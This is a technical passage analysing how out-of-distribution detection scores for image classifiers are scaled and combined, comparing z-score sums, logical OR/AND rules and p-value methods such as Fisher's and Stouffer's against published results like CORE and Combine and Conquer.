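This seems to do little harm to *CORE*'s ranking, since its AUROC is almost as high with 1% of the ImageNet training data as with all of it. The gap matters more for false alarms. If a developer set the threshold on the same 13 images per class, new ID images would look more anomalous than the calibration images, and more than the planned 5% of them would trigger false alarms. FPR95 doesn't measure this effect, because its threshold comes from the ID test images.

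PLUS avoids both sources of bias. Shin and Kim fit their class-specific distance on up to 300 training images per class, then compute one mean and one standard deviation for each score on validation images and freeze them. They use only the validation images that the network classifies correctly. An ImageNet classifier gets roughly a fifth of its validation images wrong and tends to be less confident about those. If their energies average 1.5 standard deviations higher, including them would raise the overall standard deviation by 17%, so leaving them out gives energy 17% more weight.

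Yang and colleagues did not test *CORE* with held-out statistics, so the size of the benefit is unknown. A developer who has only training images can at least leave each one out of its own comparison, by skipping the self-match in KNN or removing the image from its class average. This takes little computation, but it does not correct for the network's extra confidence on its training data. Held-out images are safer, and the developer doesn't need many.

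### How many images are enough?

For $n$ independent images and a roughly normal score, the standard errors are

$$\text{SE}(\hat m) = \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt n}, \qquad \text{SE}(\hat\sigma) \approx \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{2(n-1)}} .$$

The table gives both as a percentage of the true standard deviation. The larger sample is the size of *CORE*'s ImageNet calibration set.

| ID images | Error in the mean | Error in the standard deviation |
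|---|---|---|
| 50 | 14.1% | 10.1% |
| 12,812 | 0.9% | 0.6% |

With 50 images, each score's estimated standard deviation is typically off by about 10%. If the errors are independent, the ratio between the weights is off by about 14%, which turns an intended 50:50 split into roughly 53:47. This is well inside the range where *CORE*'s AUROC barely changes, so 50 held-out images should be enough to put two well-behaved scores on a common scale. Setting a 5% threshold reliably takes more images, because with 50 the threshold depends on only the two or three most anomalous ones.

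Long tails make the estimate of the standard deviation less precise. For an exponential score, which has a long tail on one side, the error is about 20% with 50 images and 1.2% with 12,812. Images that resemble each other, such as consecutive frames from one camera, also carry less information than the same number of independent images.

### What a z-score does not equalise

Two z-scored scores have the same mean and standard deviation on ID data, but their distributions can still have different shapes, so the same z-score can be rare for one score and fairly common for the other. Reehorst and Schniter show this difference in shape for two scores from the same network, the length of the feature vector and the similarity to the nearest training image. The histograms of these scores on CIFAR-10 look very different.

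The share of ID images that exceed $z = 3$ depends on the shape of the score's distribution. For a normal score it is 0.13%, or about one image in 740. For an exponential score whose long tail points towards anomalous values, it is 1.8%, or about one in 55, because an exponential score with a mean and standard deviation of 1 reaches $z = 3$ at a value of 4, which it exceeds with probability $e^{-4}$.

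An image with z-scores of 3 on the normal score and 0 on the exponential score has a standardised sum of 3, as does an image with these values swapped. Yet a z-score of 3 or more is almost 14 times rarer on the normal score than on the exponential score. The mismatch arises because equally rare values of the two scores can have different z-scores.

| Share of ID images above this value | Normal score | Exponential score |
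|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.84 | 0.61 |
| 10% | 1.28 | 1.30 |
| 5% | 1.64 | 2.00 |
| 1% | 2.33 | 3.61 |
| 0.1% | 3.09 | 5.91 |

At the 10% level the two scores agree almost perfectly. As the threshold gets stricter, they diverge, and the exponential score produces a growing share of the false alarms. This kind of mismatch therefore does more harm at strict thresholds.

If the exponential score's long tail points towards non-anomalous values instead, no ID image has a z-score above 1, whereas 6.7% of ID images exceed 1.5 on a normally distributed score. The standardised sum still counts a z-score of 1.5 equally on both scores.

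A distribution with several peaks causes a different problem, because an energy that is unusual for its class can be close to the overall mean. Suppose half the classes have energies around −14 and half around −8, each with a standard deviation of 1. Over all classes, the mean is −11 and the standard deviation is 3.2. If the network assigns an image with an energy of −10 to a class in the −14 group, that energy is four standard deviations above the group's mean, but its z-score over all classes is only 0.3.

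Standardising separately for each predicted class would catch this image, but it requires enough data for every class. With 13 images per class, the error in each standard deviation would be about 20%. *CORE* and PLUS use one mean and one standard deviation for all classes, which is less sensitive to differences between classes but much easier to estimate.

### Other ways to scale

Earlier detectors scaled their scores more crudely. CSI, a 2020 detector that Reehorst and Schniter describe, rotates each image four ways and adds two terms for each rotation. The first is the similarity to the nearest training image multiplied by the length of the feature vector, and the second is a logit from a classifier that predicts the rotation. CSI divides the first term by the average feature length on the training data and the second by its own average on the same data.

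Dividing by the mean makes the scores similar in size but not necessarily in spread, and the result depends on where each score's zero lies. In the earlier example, energy has a mean of −11 and a standard deviation of 2, and KNN distance has a mean of 0.60 and a standard deviation of 0.10. Dividing each score by the absolute value of its mean happens to give nearly equal spreads, 0.18 and 0.17. Adding 10 to every energy would not change how energy ranks images, but it would move the mean to −1 and raise energy's weight to 12 times that of KNN distance. Dividing by the negative mean itself would reverse the score's direction.

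In *Far Away in the Deep Space*, Galesso, Argus and Brox (2022) scaled the scores using their extremes on the training data instead. To detect unfamiliar objects in road scenes pixel by pixel, they divided a nearest-neighbour distance by its training maximum and added it to a min-max scaled energy score.

Galesso and colleagues tested the sum on this scale with four networks, two datasets and two metrics, and it beat both components in 14 of the 16 comparisons. They write that it always did, but their results contain two exceptions. On the StreetHazards dataset with a ViT-S network, adding the energy lowered average precision (precision averaged over many thresholds) from 45.7% to 43.9%. On RoadAnomaly with ConvNeXt, the false-positive rate rose from 40.0% to 41.7%. They did not compare their scaling with z-scores, so the scaling may not have caused these losses.

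The weakness of min-max scaling is that only two images, those with the lowest and highest scores, determine the scale. With 50 ID images, normally distributed and exponentially distributed scores both have an average range of about 4.5 standard deviations, so min-max scaling weights them equally, as z-scores would. With 12,812 images, the average ranges are about 7.8 and 10.0 standard deviations, so the exponential score gets 22% less weight than the normal one, although neither distribution has changed.

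In a sample of 12,812, a single corrupted image whose score lies 20 standard deviations above the mean can roughly triple the range of a normally distributed score, but it raises the standard deviation by only 1.5%. Dividing the score by its range would then cut its weight to about a third. In a sample of 50, the same image would also triple the standard deviation.

Using the median and the median absolute deviation (MAD) instead of the mean and standard deviation protects against outliers. The MAD is the median distance of the scores from their median, and for normally distributed scores, multiplying it by 1.48 gives the standard deviation. One corrupted image in 50 hardly changes the median or the MAD. However, with 50 normally distributed scores, the typical error in the estimated standard deviation rises from 10% to about 16%.

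The MAD also worsens the problem of unequal tails, because it ignores how far the tail extends. For the exponential score above, the estimated spread is 0.71 instead of 1, which gives the score 40% more weight. The value that had a z-score of 3 now gets 4.6, even though 1.8% of ID images still exceed it. If more than half of the ID images have the same score, as can happen when softmax probabilities round to 1, the MAD is zero and the method fails because it would divide by zero.

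Using ranks corrects directly for differences in the shape of the scores' distributions. The detector replaces each score with the share of calibration images that score lower, so a value of 0.99 is equally rare for every score. Reehorst and Schniter then convert these shares into the corresponding z-values of a normal distribution. Adding those values and dividing by the square root of the number of scores is Stouffer's method, a classical way to combine statistical tests that also works on p-values.

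However, ranks discard all information about distance beyond the most extreme calibration image. An OOD image just past that point gets the same rank as one ten standard deviations further out, and in Reehorst and Schniter's formula both get an infinite z-value. Counting the new image as part of the sample keeps the value finite but caps it at 2.06 with 50 calibration images and 3.78 with 12,812. So with a small calibration set, one extremely anomalous score can add only about 2 to the sum, while a z-score has no such limit.

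## Does adding scores amount to a logical OR?

Yang and colleagues justify the sum in *CORE* by its "OR semantics". In logic, "A or B" is true whenever A is true, whether or not B is. A detector that worked this way would flag an image with an anomalous residual even if the classifier was confident about its label. The standardised sum doesn't do this, because a very normal value of one score can cancel an anomalous value of the other.

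Other work on combining anomaly scores uses "OR" for the maximum rather than the sum. *Ensemble Learning with Unsupervised and Semi-Supervised Models for New Physics Searches* (2026), which looks for unusual particle collisions, calls the maximum of the scaled scores "OR" and their minimum "AND". *Uncertainty-Driven Anomaly Detection for Psychotic Relapse Using Smartwatches* (2026) describes the maximum and minimum of a heart score and a sleep score in the same way. The maximum is a literal OR because it passes a threshold exactly when at least one of the scores does.

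### The regions each rule flags

With two scores, each input is a point in a plane. *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection by Combining Existing Post-hoc Methods* (2024) treats a combined detector as a choice of which region of this plane to flag, provided that raising a score never turns a flagged input into an accepted one. The sum, the strict OR and the strict AND all meet this condition, but they flag regions of different shapes.

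Suppose the two z-scores are independent and normally distributed on ID data, and the developer tolerates false alarms on 5% of ID inputs. The rules are then

$$\text{sum: } z_1 + z_2 > 2.33, \qquad \text{OR: } \max(z_1, z_2) > 1.95, \qquad \text{AND: } \min(z_1, z_2) > 0.76 .$$

The sum has a standard deviation of $\sqrt 2$, so its threshold is 1.645 × $\sqrt 2$. The OR rule accepts an ID input when both scores are below the threshold $t$, so $\Phi(t)^2 = 0.95$, where $\Phi(t)$ is the share of a normal distribution below $t$. The AND rule flags an ID input when both scores exceed $t$, so $(1-\Phi(t))^2 = 0.05$.

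The OR accepts everything below and to the left of the corner at (1.95, 1.95). The sum's boundary is a diagonal line that cuts off this corner, so the sum flags some inputs that the OR accepts because they are only moderately unusual on both scores. The sum also accepts inputs that are very unusual on one score and very normal on the other, which the OR flags. Three inputs show the difference.

| Input ($z_1$, $z_2$) | Sum | Strict OR | Strict AND |
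|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 0) | flags (3.0) | flags (3.0) | accepts (0.0) |
| (3, −1) | accepts (2.0) | flags (3.0) | accepts (−1.0) |
| (1.3, 1.3) | flags (2.6) | accepts (1.3) | flags (1.3) |

Adding the scores is therefore not equivalent to a logical OR. The sum misses (3, −1), where one score is clearly anomalous, and flags (1.3, 1.3), where neither score would trigger an alarm alone. Only about half of the ID inputs that the sum wrongly flags are also false alarms under the OR.

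A strict OR does not need a common scale. The developer can give each score its own threshold, in this case the value that about 2.5% of ID inputs exceed, and flag any input that exceeds either threshold. This also avoids the problem of unequal tails. Both logical rules also have p-value versions, and *Combine and Conquer* (2024) converts 14 detectors' scores to p-values before combining them.

### Masking

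Masking is the cancellation that makes the sum miss (3, −1). It becomes less frequent as the anomalous score becomes more extreme. If the first z-score is 3 and the second is an ordinary ID value, the sum misses the input whenever the second falls below −0.67, which happens 25% of the time. The sum misses 43% of inputs when the first z-score is 2.5, 5% when it is 4, and 0.4% when it is 5. The OR flags all of these inputs. The sum is therefore almost an OR for extreme anomalies, and the two rules disagree mostly when the anomalous score is between about 2 and 4.

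Masking could have made the detector miss the example image worked through for *CORE*. If the network had been more confident about the label, with an energy of −11 instead of −8.02, the sum would have fallen from 3.49 to 2.00, below the threshold of 2.3. The detector would then have accepted the image even though its residual was just as unusual.

The shape of the second score's distribution determines how much it can offset a high first score. An exponentially distributed score with its long tail on the anomalous side never has a z-score below −1, so it can subtract at most 1 from the sum. Energy has no such limit, because the logits can be arbitrarily large.

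A developer can remove masking by setting negative z-scores to zero, so that a score can raise the alarm but never argue against it. *Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection on Deep Probabilistic Generative Models* (2021) does this with z-scores from the layers of a generative model. Its general formula is

$$s(x) = \Big(\sum_i \max(0, z_i)^p\Big)^{1/p} .$$

The experiments in that paper use $p = \infty$, which gives the largest clipped score and hence a strict OR. With $p = 1$, the formula gives a clipped sum. For two independent normal scores, a threshold of 2.41 on the clipped sum gives a 5% false-alarm rate and flags all three inputs in the table above.

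### How many OOD inputs does each rule catch?

How the OOD inputs shift the two scores determines which rule catches more of them overall. The table below gives the percentage of OOD inputs that each rule detects with 5% false alarms. These percentages are calculated, assuming that the OOD scores have the same standard deviation as the ID scores and differ only in their means.

| OOD inputs | Score A alone | Sum | Strict OR | Strict AND | Clipped sum |
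|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All shift A by 3 | 91 | 68 | 86 | 22 | 80 |
| Half shift A by 3, half shift B by 3 | 48 | 68 | 86 | 22 | 80 |
| All shift both scores by 2 | 64 | 88 | 77 | 80 | 87 |
| All shift A by 3 and B by −1 | 91 | 41 | 85 | 4 | 74 |

When only score A responds to OOD inputs, adding score B contributes only noise. The threshold rises from 1.64 to 2.33 while the average total for OOD inputs is still only 3 higher, so detection falls from 91% to 68%. With an OR, detection falls only to 86%, because dividing the false alarms between the two scores raises the threshold for score A from 1.64 to 1.95.

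Calling the sum an OR makes some sense in the half-and-half case. A detector that uses one score misses nearly all of one half of the OOD inputs and catches 48% overall. The sum covers both kinds and catches 68%, and nobody has to know in advance which kind will appear. But it catches 18 percentage points fewer than the OR.

The order reverses when OOD inputs shift both scores, and the sum detects more of them than the OR. If each score shifts by 2, their sum averages 4, well above its threshold, and the sum detects 88% of OOD inputs. The OR checks separately whether each score exceeds 1.95, so it can't combine the evidence from two moderately high scores. Between these cases, if an OOD input shifts score A by 3, the sum matches the OR once score B shifts by about 1.

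Likelihood ratios explain the pattern. For a given false-alarm rate, the best possible rule flags the inputs that are most probable under the OOD distribution relative to the ID distribution. If every OOD input shifts both scores by $\delta$, the logarithm of this ratio is

$$\delta(z_1 + z_2) - \delta^2 ,$$

so ranking inputs by the sum is optimal. If half of the OOD inputs shift one score by $\delta$ and half the other, the best ranking is instead by

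$$\log\!\big(e^{\delta z_1} + e^{\delta z_2}\big) .$$

With $\delta = 3$, dividing this expression by 3 gives a value within 0.23 of the larger z-score, so the best rule is close to a strict OR. With a small $\delta$, the expression ranks inputs almost exactly as the sum does. Adding the scores therefore works well for weak anomalies, even when each OOD input affects only one score.

In these examples, the clipped sum does one point worse than the plain sum when both scores shift and 12 points better when only one does. However, it gives a quarter of ID inputs a score of zero, which discards information that could matter for AUROC when anomalies are weak.

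### *CORE*'s comparison of combination rules

Yang and colleagues compared the sum with two other ways of combining the same z-scores, the maximum and "softmin", a smooth version of the minimum. Their scores are high for normal inputs, so a low score signals an anomaly. The minimum is low whenever either score is low, so softmin is the closer match to a strict OR, while the maximum is low only when both are low, which makes it a strict AND. The figures are average AUROC in per cent, with the better of the two component scores for comparison.

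| Setting | Better component | Sum | Softmin (near OR) | Maximum (AND) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 80.3 | 82.1 | 80.9 | 79.9 |
| WideResNet, CIFAR-100 | 77.2 | 80.8 | 79.8 | 79.0 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 84.3 | 86.7 | 85.9 | 84.2 |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet | 82.3 | 84.3 | 82.8 | 83.3 |
| Swin-B, ImageNet | 88.2 | 90.7 | 89.4 | 87.3 |
| Average | 82.5 | 84.9 | 83.8 | 82.7 |

The experiment supports adding the scores but weakens the OR explanation for why adding them works. Yang and colleagues label the first rule "Sum (OR)" and take its win as support for OR semantics, but the rule closer to a literal OR came second in four settings and last in one.

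*CORE* doesn't give its softmin formula, only a parameter, $\tau = 5$, so it is unclear how close softmin comes to a strict OR. If $\tau$ multiplies the scores inside the exponentials, as in $-\tfrac{1}{\tau}\log\sum_i e^{-\tau s_i}$, softmin is within 0.14 of the true minimum. If $\tau$ divides them, softmin ranks images almost as the sum does. The second version would probably have scored much closer to the sum's 84.9%, so the first seems more likely.

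The sum's lead makes sense given how weak the individual scores are. An AUROC of about 80%, roughly what energy and membership each average, corresponds to a shift of only 1.2 standard deviations under the normal model. To turn shifts into AUROC, *Circe* (2026) gives a formula for any weighted sum of normal scores. For two independent z-scores with equal weights and shifts $\delta_1$ and $\delta_2$, it reduces to

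$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\delta_1 + \delta_2}{2}\right) .$$

If every OOD image shifts both scores by 1.2, the sum has an AUROC of 88.5%, and numerical integration gives 84.9% for the OR. If every OOD image shifts only one score by 1.2, the OR has the higher AUROC, at 74.3% against 72.6% for the sum. The sum gains more in the first case than it loses in the second, so it would lead by about one point on an even mixture of the two, similar to its measured lead over softmin. However, real scores are neither exactly normal nor independent, and correlation between them changes the gain.

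Under the same model, the OR and the AND have identical AUROCs when both scores shift equally. Softmin beats the maximum in four of the five settings, which suggests that some OOD images are anomalous on only one score. This is weak evidence, because skewed score distributions could produce the same result.

AUROC also averages over all thresholds, including those that would reject half of the ID inputs, which a deployed detector would not use. A small difference in AUROC can therefore accompany a much larger difference in detection at a strict threshold. In the calculation above with shifts of 3 on one score, the OR leads by four points of AUROC (97.1% to 93.3%) but by 18 points of detection at 5% false alarms. *CORE* reports no FPR95 for softmin or the maximum.

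### Confident mistakes

The case for a strict OR is strongest for inputs that the classifier mislabels with high confidence. Yang and colleagues cite these inputs as a strength of *CORE*, because the membership score can detect what the energy misses. In a sum, though, the membership score must first offset a strongly negative energy z-score. The last row of the detection table shows that the sum detects 41% of such inputs, while the OR detects 85%.

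In *CORE*'s ResNet-50 results, the energies of ImageNet-O images overlap heavily with those of ID images, while the residual cosines separate the two groups. The sum raises AUROC from 75.0% for energy alone to 92.9%, so the membership score makes up for most of what energy misses. Yet normalised Mahalanobis, which doesn't use the energy, is 2.4 points ahead of the sum. It is also ahead on Swin-B, by 93.3% to 92.6%, but behind on ViT-B/16, by 85.5% to 87.1%. Dilution by the energy could explain why the sum falls behind on ResNet-50 and Swin-B. Testing this directly would require comparing the sum with membership alone on ImageNet-O, but *CORE* reports the membership results only as averages over all eight datasets.

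*TriScore* (Gursoy and Mansard, 2026) tested a softer alternative to the OR more directly. It combined three z-scored signals from one classifier: the energy, how easily a small change in the features would alter the prediction, and how much the prediction changes when the image is flipped or cropped. One version averages the three, which ranks images exactly as the sum does. The other computes how far each z-score exceeds a percentile of the ID scores (the 90th for energy and the 70th for the others) and gives more weight to the signals with the largest excess.

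If an input has z-scores of 3 for energy and −1 for each of the other two scores, the plain average is 0.33, well below the 0.95 threshold that gives 5% false alarms when the scores are independent and normal. The adaptive weights put about 90% of the weight on energy and give 2.59. A weighted average can't exceed the largest z-score, so its threshold for the same false alarm rate is at most 2.12, the threshold for a strict OR on three scores. The adaptive version therefore flags the input that the plain average misses.

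On ordinary OOD images, the plain average and the adaptive version performed almost equally well, with AUROCs of 82.9% and 82.7% averaged over four ImageNet classifiers. On ImageNet photographs that ten attack methods had altered to make the classifier mislabel them, the adaptive version scored 65.8% and the plain average 61.9%. Gursoy and Mansard attribute the gain to cases where one signal is far outside its normal range while the others look typical, which is when masking does the most harm.

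This is good evidence that the best rule depends on the inputs, but it doesn't isolate confident mistakes, because some of the attacks push an image only just past the boundary between two classes, where the classifier is unsure. An AUROC of 65.8% is also poor, and the attacks targeted the classifier, not the detector.

### More than two scores

The difference between the rules grows with the number of scores. The table extends the earlier calculation to more independent scores, again with 5% false alarms, and gives the percentage of OOD inputs each rule detects.

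| Number of scores | One shifts by 3: sum | One shifts by 3: OR | All shift by 1: sum | All shift by 1: OR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 68 | 86 | 41 | 31 |
| 5 | 38 | 76 | 72 | 39 |
| 10 | 24 | 68 | 94 | 45 |

With ten scores, a strong anomaly in only one almost disappears in the sum because the other nine add noise. The sum is very sensitive, however, to weak anomalies in all ten scores, even if none would be noticeable alone. Simple summation is therefore a poor fit for a developer who adds detectors in the hope that at least one will catch each kind of anomaly.

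Statisticians know this as the contrast between sparse signals, which affect a few measurements, and dense ones, which affect many. *Bootstrapping $\ell_p$-Statistics in High Dimensions* (2020) proves that large exponents, which make a statistic behave like a maximum, suit sparse signals, while small exponents suit dense ones. According to *Asymptotic Independence of the Sum and Maximum of Dependent Random Variables* (2022), either kind of test, used in the wrong case, can detect signals no more often than it raises false alarms. These results concern sums of squares, which avoid masking because squared terms are never negative. But a sum of squares would also treat an unusually normal score as evidence of an anomaly.

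A factory-inspection experiment by Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Training-Free Logical and Structural Anomaly Detection via Calibrated Fusion*, shows dilution in practice. Their detector looks for structural defects, such as scratches, and logical ones, such as a bag with too few screws. It uses five scores, some of which respond mainly to one kind of defect. *SALAD* (2025) had combined three scores for the same task with a standardised sum. Li, Yu and colleagues instead divide each score by its 99th percentile on normal images and combine the results with a p-norm,

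$$S = \Big(\sum_i \hat s_i^{\,p}\Big)^{1/p}, \qquad p = 6 .$$

An exponent of $p = 1$ gives the sum, and a very large $p$ gives the maximum. With $p = 6$ and five scores, the result is at most 31% above the largest score, so this rule is much closer to an OR than to a sum. It reached an average AUROC of 92.5%, compared with 90.6% for the sum of the same calibrated scores.

Taking the maximum of the scores' ranks gave only 89.0%. Li, Yu and colleagues conclude that a maximum is too sensitive to outliers in a single score. That may be right, but ranks also discard how far a score lies beyond those of normal images, so the comparison changes two things at once. The evidence is even weaker for their claim that the scores already contain almost all the necessary information. They base it on an oracle that achieves nearly 100% by using the true labels to pick the best score for each image. If such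 an oracle took the highest of five scores for every defective image and the lowest for every normal one, it would reach 99.6% even on scores that were pure noise.

Irrelevant scores can also hurt detection under an OR-like rule. On a second dataset with only structural defects, the two scores designed for them reached 99.1% under the p-norm, but all five together reached 78.4%. Independent, well-calibrated noise should lower performance far less than that, so the extra scores probably responded strongly to harmless variation in some normal images. One such score can cause many false alarms under an OR, while a sum dilutes both its errors and its correct alarms. *DCSO* (2019) cites a similar trade-off from Aggarwal's work on outlier detection, where averaging brings limited gains and the maximum is riskier but can gain more.

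Some detectors use both operations. *SMAD* (2026), which monitors time series, averages the z-scores of detectors that look for the same pattern, such as a brief spike or a lasting change in level. It then rescales the averages and takes the largest. Averaging reduces noise among detectors that should agree, and taking the maximum prevents detectors designed for other patterns from diluting the score for a spike. *How to spot outliers* (2026) uses a weighted average but overrides it when at least three methods each raise a red flag. The override preserves a signal shared by several methods, but if only one method responds to an anomaly, the others can still lower the average enough to hide it.

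## How does the sum compare with other combination rules?

The likelihood ratio explains why the sum suits anomalies that shift both scores and an OR rule suits those that shift only one. It also gives the best weights for a sum, but finding them requires knowing how the OOD inputs will shift each score. Other rules, meant to improve on equal weights, use p-values, products, curved boundaries or weights learned from examples. Researchers who have compared such rules with a plain sum have mostly found gains below one point of AUROC.

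### The best weights for a known shift

Suppose the $k$ scores are independent and normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 1 on both ID and OOD inputs, and OOD inputs raise the mean of score $i$ by $\delta_i$. The logarithm of the likelihood ratio is then

$$\sum_i \delta_i z_i - \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i \delta_i^2 .$$

The second term is the same for every input, so the best possible rule ranks inputs by a weighted sum, with each score weighted in proportion to its shift. Only the ratios between the shifts affect the ranking, because doubling every shift just doubles every weight. Equal weights are therefore best only if all the shifts are equal.

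A sum with weights $w_i$ separates the mean OOD input from the mean ID input by

$$d' = \frac{\sum_i w_i \delta_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i w_i^2}}$$

standard deviations. The table uses this formula to calculate the percentage of OOD inputs that two scores detect with 5% false alarms.

| Shift in A and B | Equal weights | Best weights |
|---|---|---|
| 2 and 2 | 88 | 88 |
| 2 and 1 | 68 | 72 |
| 2 and 0.5 | 55 | 66 |
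| 2 and 0 | 41 | 64 |

Equal weighting loses only four points when one shift is twice the other, but the loss becomes serious when one score hardly changes for anomalies.

Reehorst and Schniter point out that no single rule is best against every shift. With one score, flagging the highest values is optimal however large the shift. With two or more, the optimal rule depends on the direction of the shift, which a developer without OOD data doesn't know. If the developer gives score A twice the weight of score B, but the anomalies shift A by 1 and B by 2, detection is 56%, compared with 68% for equal weights. A developer with no reason to favour either score would gain four points over equal weights by guessing right and lose about 13 by guessing wrong.

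When the scores are correlated, the best weights are $\Sigma^{-1}\delta$, where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the scores and $\delta$ is the vector of their mean shifts between ID and OOD inputs. This assumes that $\Sigma$ is the same for ID and OOD inputs. For two z-scores with equal shifts, equal weights are still best at any correlation.

### Converting scores to p-values

All of this assumes that the scores are normally distributed. P-values, like ranks, avoid this assumption. A p-value is the share of ID inputs at least as anomalous as the new one, so a low value signals an anomaly. The p-values of ID inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

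Stouffer's method converts each score's p-value $p$ to a normal value, $\Phi^{-1}(1-p)$, and adds these values. If each score is normally distributed on ID data, these values are exactly the z-scores, so Stouffer's method ranks inputs in the same order as the standardised sum, even if the OOD scores are not normal.

The two rules differ for other distributions. If a score is exponentially distributed with its long tail on the anomalous side, Stouffer's method converts a z-score of 3 to 2.09 and a z-score of 9 to 3.91. This compresses the long tail, which would otherwise give the score too much influence at strict thresholds.

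Other p-value rules behave less like a sum. The table gives the combined p-value in per cent for two inputs, assuming the scores are independent. A detector with a 5% false-alarm rate flags an input if the combined value is below 5. In the Simes formula, $p_{(i)}$ is the $i$-th smallest p-value.

| Rule | Statistic | p-values 0.01 and 0.80 | p-values 0.08 and 0.08 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fisher | $-2\sum_i \ln p_i$ | 4.7 | 3.9 |
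| Stouffer | $\sum_i \Phi^{-1}(1-p_i)/\sqrt k$ | 14.7 | 2.3 |
| Tippett | $\min_i p_i$ | 2.0 | 15.4 |
| Simes | $\min_i k\,p_{(i)}/i$ | 2.0 | 8.0 |
| Wilkinson | $\max_i p_i$ | 64.0 | 0.6 |

The calculations for the first input, which is very unusual on one score and rather normal on the other, go as follows.

- Fisher's statistic is −2(ln 0.01 + ln 0.80) = 9.66. For independent ID scores it follows a chi-squared distribution with $2k$ degrees of freedom, here 4, and exceeds 9.66 with a probability of 4.7%.
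- Stouffer's method converts the p-values to 2.33 and −0.84. Their sum divided by $\sqrt 2$ is 1.05, which a standard normal variable exceeds 14.7% of the time.
- Tippett's rule takes the smaller value, 0.01. The chance that at least one of two ID p-values is this low is 1 − 0.99² = 2.0%.
- Simes's rule doubles the smaller value, leaves the larger one alone and takes the lower result, 0.02.
- Wilkinson's rule takes the larger value, 0.80. Both ID p-values fall below it with a probability of 0.80² = 64%.

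Tippett's rule is a strict OR and Wilkinson's is a strict AND. Simes's rule extends the OR. With two scores and a 5% false alarm rate, it flags an input if either p-value is below 2.5% or both are below 5%.

Fisher's rule is the only one of the five that flags both inputs. A very normal score cannot subtract from Fisher's statistic, because $-2\ln p$ is never negative. With two scores and a threshold of 9.49, a p-value below 0.0087 on either score is enough to flag the input. This corresponds to a z-score of 2.38, not much higher than the strict OR's threshold of 1.95. Masking is therefore limited, whereas under Stouffer's rule a normal enough score can cancel any anomalous one. As in a sum, two moderately low p-values can also be enough together.

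Evidence from epidemic surveillance fits the likelihood-ratio argument. *Federated Epidemic Surveillance* (Lyu, Rosenfeld and Wilder, 2024) studied how to detect disease surges when hospitals share only p-values, not patient counts. In simulations with cases spread evenly across sites, Stouffer's method detected surges almost as well as a test on the pooled counts. Fisher's method did better when some sites were much larger than others.

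Lyu and colleagues also show that weighting each site in Stouffer's sum by the square root of its share of cases approximates the pooled test. This agrees with the rule for known shifts, since the same percentage rise in cases shifts a site's z-value roughly in proportion to the square root of its case count. They could choose good weights because they knew roughly how large each site was, but an OOD detector has no equivalent information about its scores.

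### Correcting for correlated scores

The chi-squared distribution for Fisher's statistic assumes independent p-values, but detectors that use the same network tend to give low p-values to the same ID images. Treating correlated scores as independent produces too many false alarms. In the extreme case, a developer counts the same detector twice, so the statistic is $-4\ln p$ and exceeds the threshold of 9.49 for 9.3% of ID inputs instead of 5%. With fourteen copies, the false-alarm rate would be 23%.

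Brown's correction, which *Combine and Conquer* uses, replaces the usual chi-squared distribution with a scaled one, $c\,\chi^2_{k'}$. The scale and the degrees of freedom come from the mean and variance of Fisher's statistic $S$ on ID data:

$$c = \frac{\operatorname{Var}(S)}{2\,\mathbb{E}[S]}, \qquad k' = \frac{2\,\mathbb{E}[S]^2}{\operatorname{Var}(S)} .$$

For the detector counted twice, the mean is 4 and the variance is 16, so $c = 2$ and $k' = 2$. The 5% threshold rises to 11.98, which is exact in this case, although the correction is generally an approximation.

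Brown's correction makes the combined score easier to interpret but no better at separating ID from OOD inputs. It changes the threshold and the combined p-value but never the ranking of the inputs, so AUROC stays the same.

The standardised sum needs a similar adjustment if a developer calculates its threshold from the normal distribution. Yang and colleagues measured correlations of up to 0.49 between *CORE*'s scores. At 0.49, the sum of two z-scores has a standard deviation of 1.73, compared with 1.41 for independent scores. If the scores are jointly normal, the threshold of 2.33 for independent scores would give about 9% false alarms. Hartung's correction, the counterpart of Brown's for Stouffer's method, estimates the average correlation on ID data and divides the sum by the larger standard deviation. Neither correction is needed if the developer sets the threshold using the sums of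 held-out ID images.

### Fourteen detectors on ImageNet

*Combine and Conquer*, which predates *CORE* by two years, has the most direct comparison of a standardised sum with p-value rules. It combined 14 detectors, including MSP, energy, KNN, the Mahalanobis score and ViM, on a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet and tested them on eight OOD datasets. As in *CORE*, the paper's minimum is the strict OR and its maximum is the strict AND. The figures are average AUROC in per cent.

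| Rule | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Fisher | 89.8 |
| Stouffer | 89.6 |
| Mean of z-scores | 89.3 |
| Simes | 89.2 |
| Mean after min-max scaling | 89.1 |
| Tippett (strict OR on p-values) | 88.5 |
| Best single detector (MaxCos) | 88.4 |
| Strict OR on z-scores | 87.4 |
| Strict AND on z-scores | 86.7 |
| Wilkinson (strict AND on p-values) | 86.5 |

The mean of the z-scores, which is equivalent to their sum, beats the best single detector by 0.9 points, and Fisher's rule beats that detector by 1.4. The sum therefore achieves nearly two-thirds of the gain from Fisher's rule.

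*Combine and Conquer* argues against z-scores because they leave the distributions with different shapes. The objection is correct in principle, but correcting the shapes makes little difference here. Stouffer's method, a standardised sum with the shapes corrected, gains only 0.3 points over the uncorrected version. The largest measured advantage of any p-value rule over the z-score mean is half a point, for one network and without error bars.

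The shape of the score distributions matters more for the strict OR, which gains 1.1 points when p-values replace z-scores. This is probably because a single detector with long-tailed scores can cause most of the OR's false alarms.

The OR's poor result also reflects the number of detectors. Many of the 14 use the same logits or features, so an unusual image is likely to shift several scores at once. This favours a sum, just as a sum of ten scores detects an anomaly that shifts each of them slightly. The result is weaker evidence about a pair of detectors chosen because their scores respond to different anomalies.

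Fisher's rule beats the best single detector on four of the eight datasets and falls short on the other four by at most 2.7 points. MaxCos, which uses cosine similarity and has the best average of the single detectors, falls 8.6 points short of the best detector on SSB-hard. Fisher's rule is therefore considerably safer than relying on MaxCos, although someone who knew the OOD data in advance could sometimes do better with a single detector.

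*Combine and Conquer* also tested every possible subset of the detectors. The best combination of four reached 91.4%, 1.6 points more than all 14 together. It consisted of MaxCos, ReAct, a relative version of the Mahalanobis distance, and GradNorm, which uses the size of the network's gradients. A detector's own AUROC is a poor guide to what it adds to a combination. GradNorm alone averaged 82.6%, the second-worst result of the 14, and removing the worst detector from the pool did not always help.

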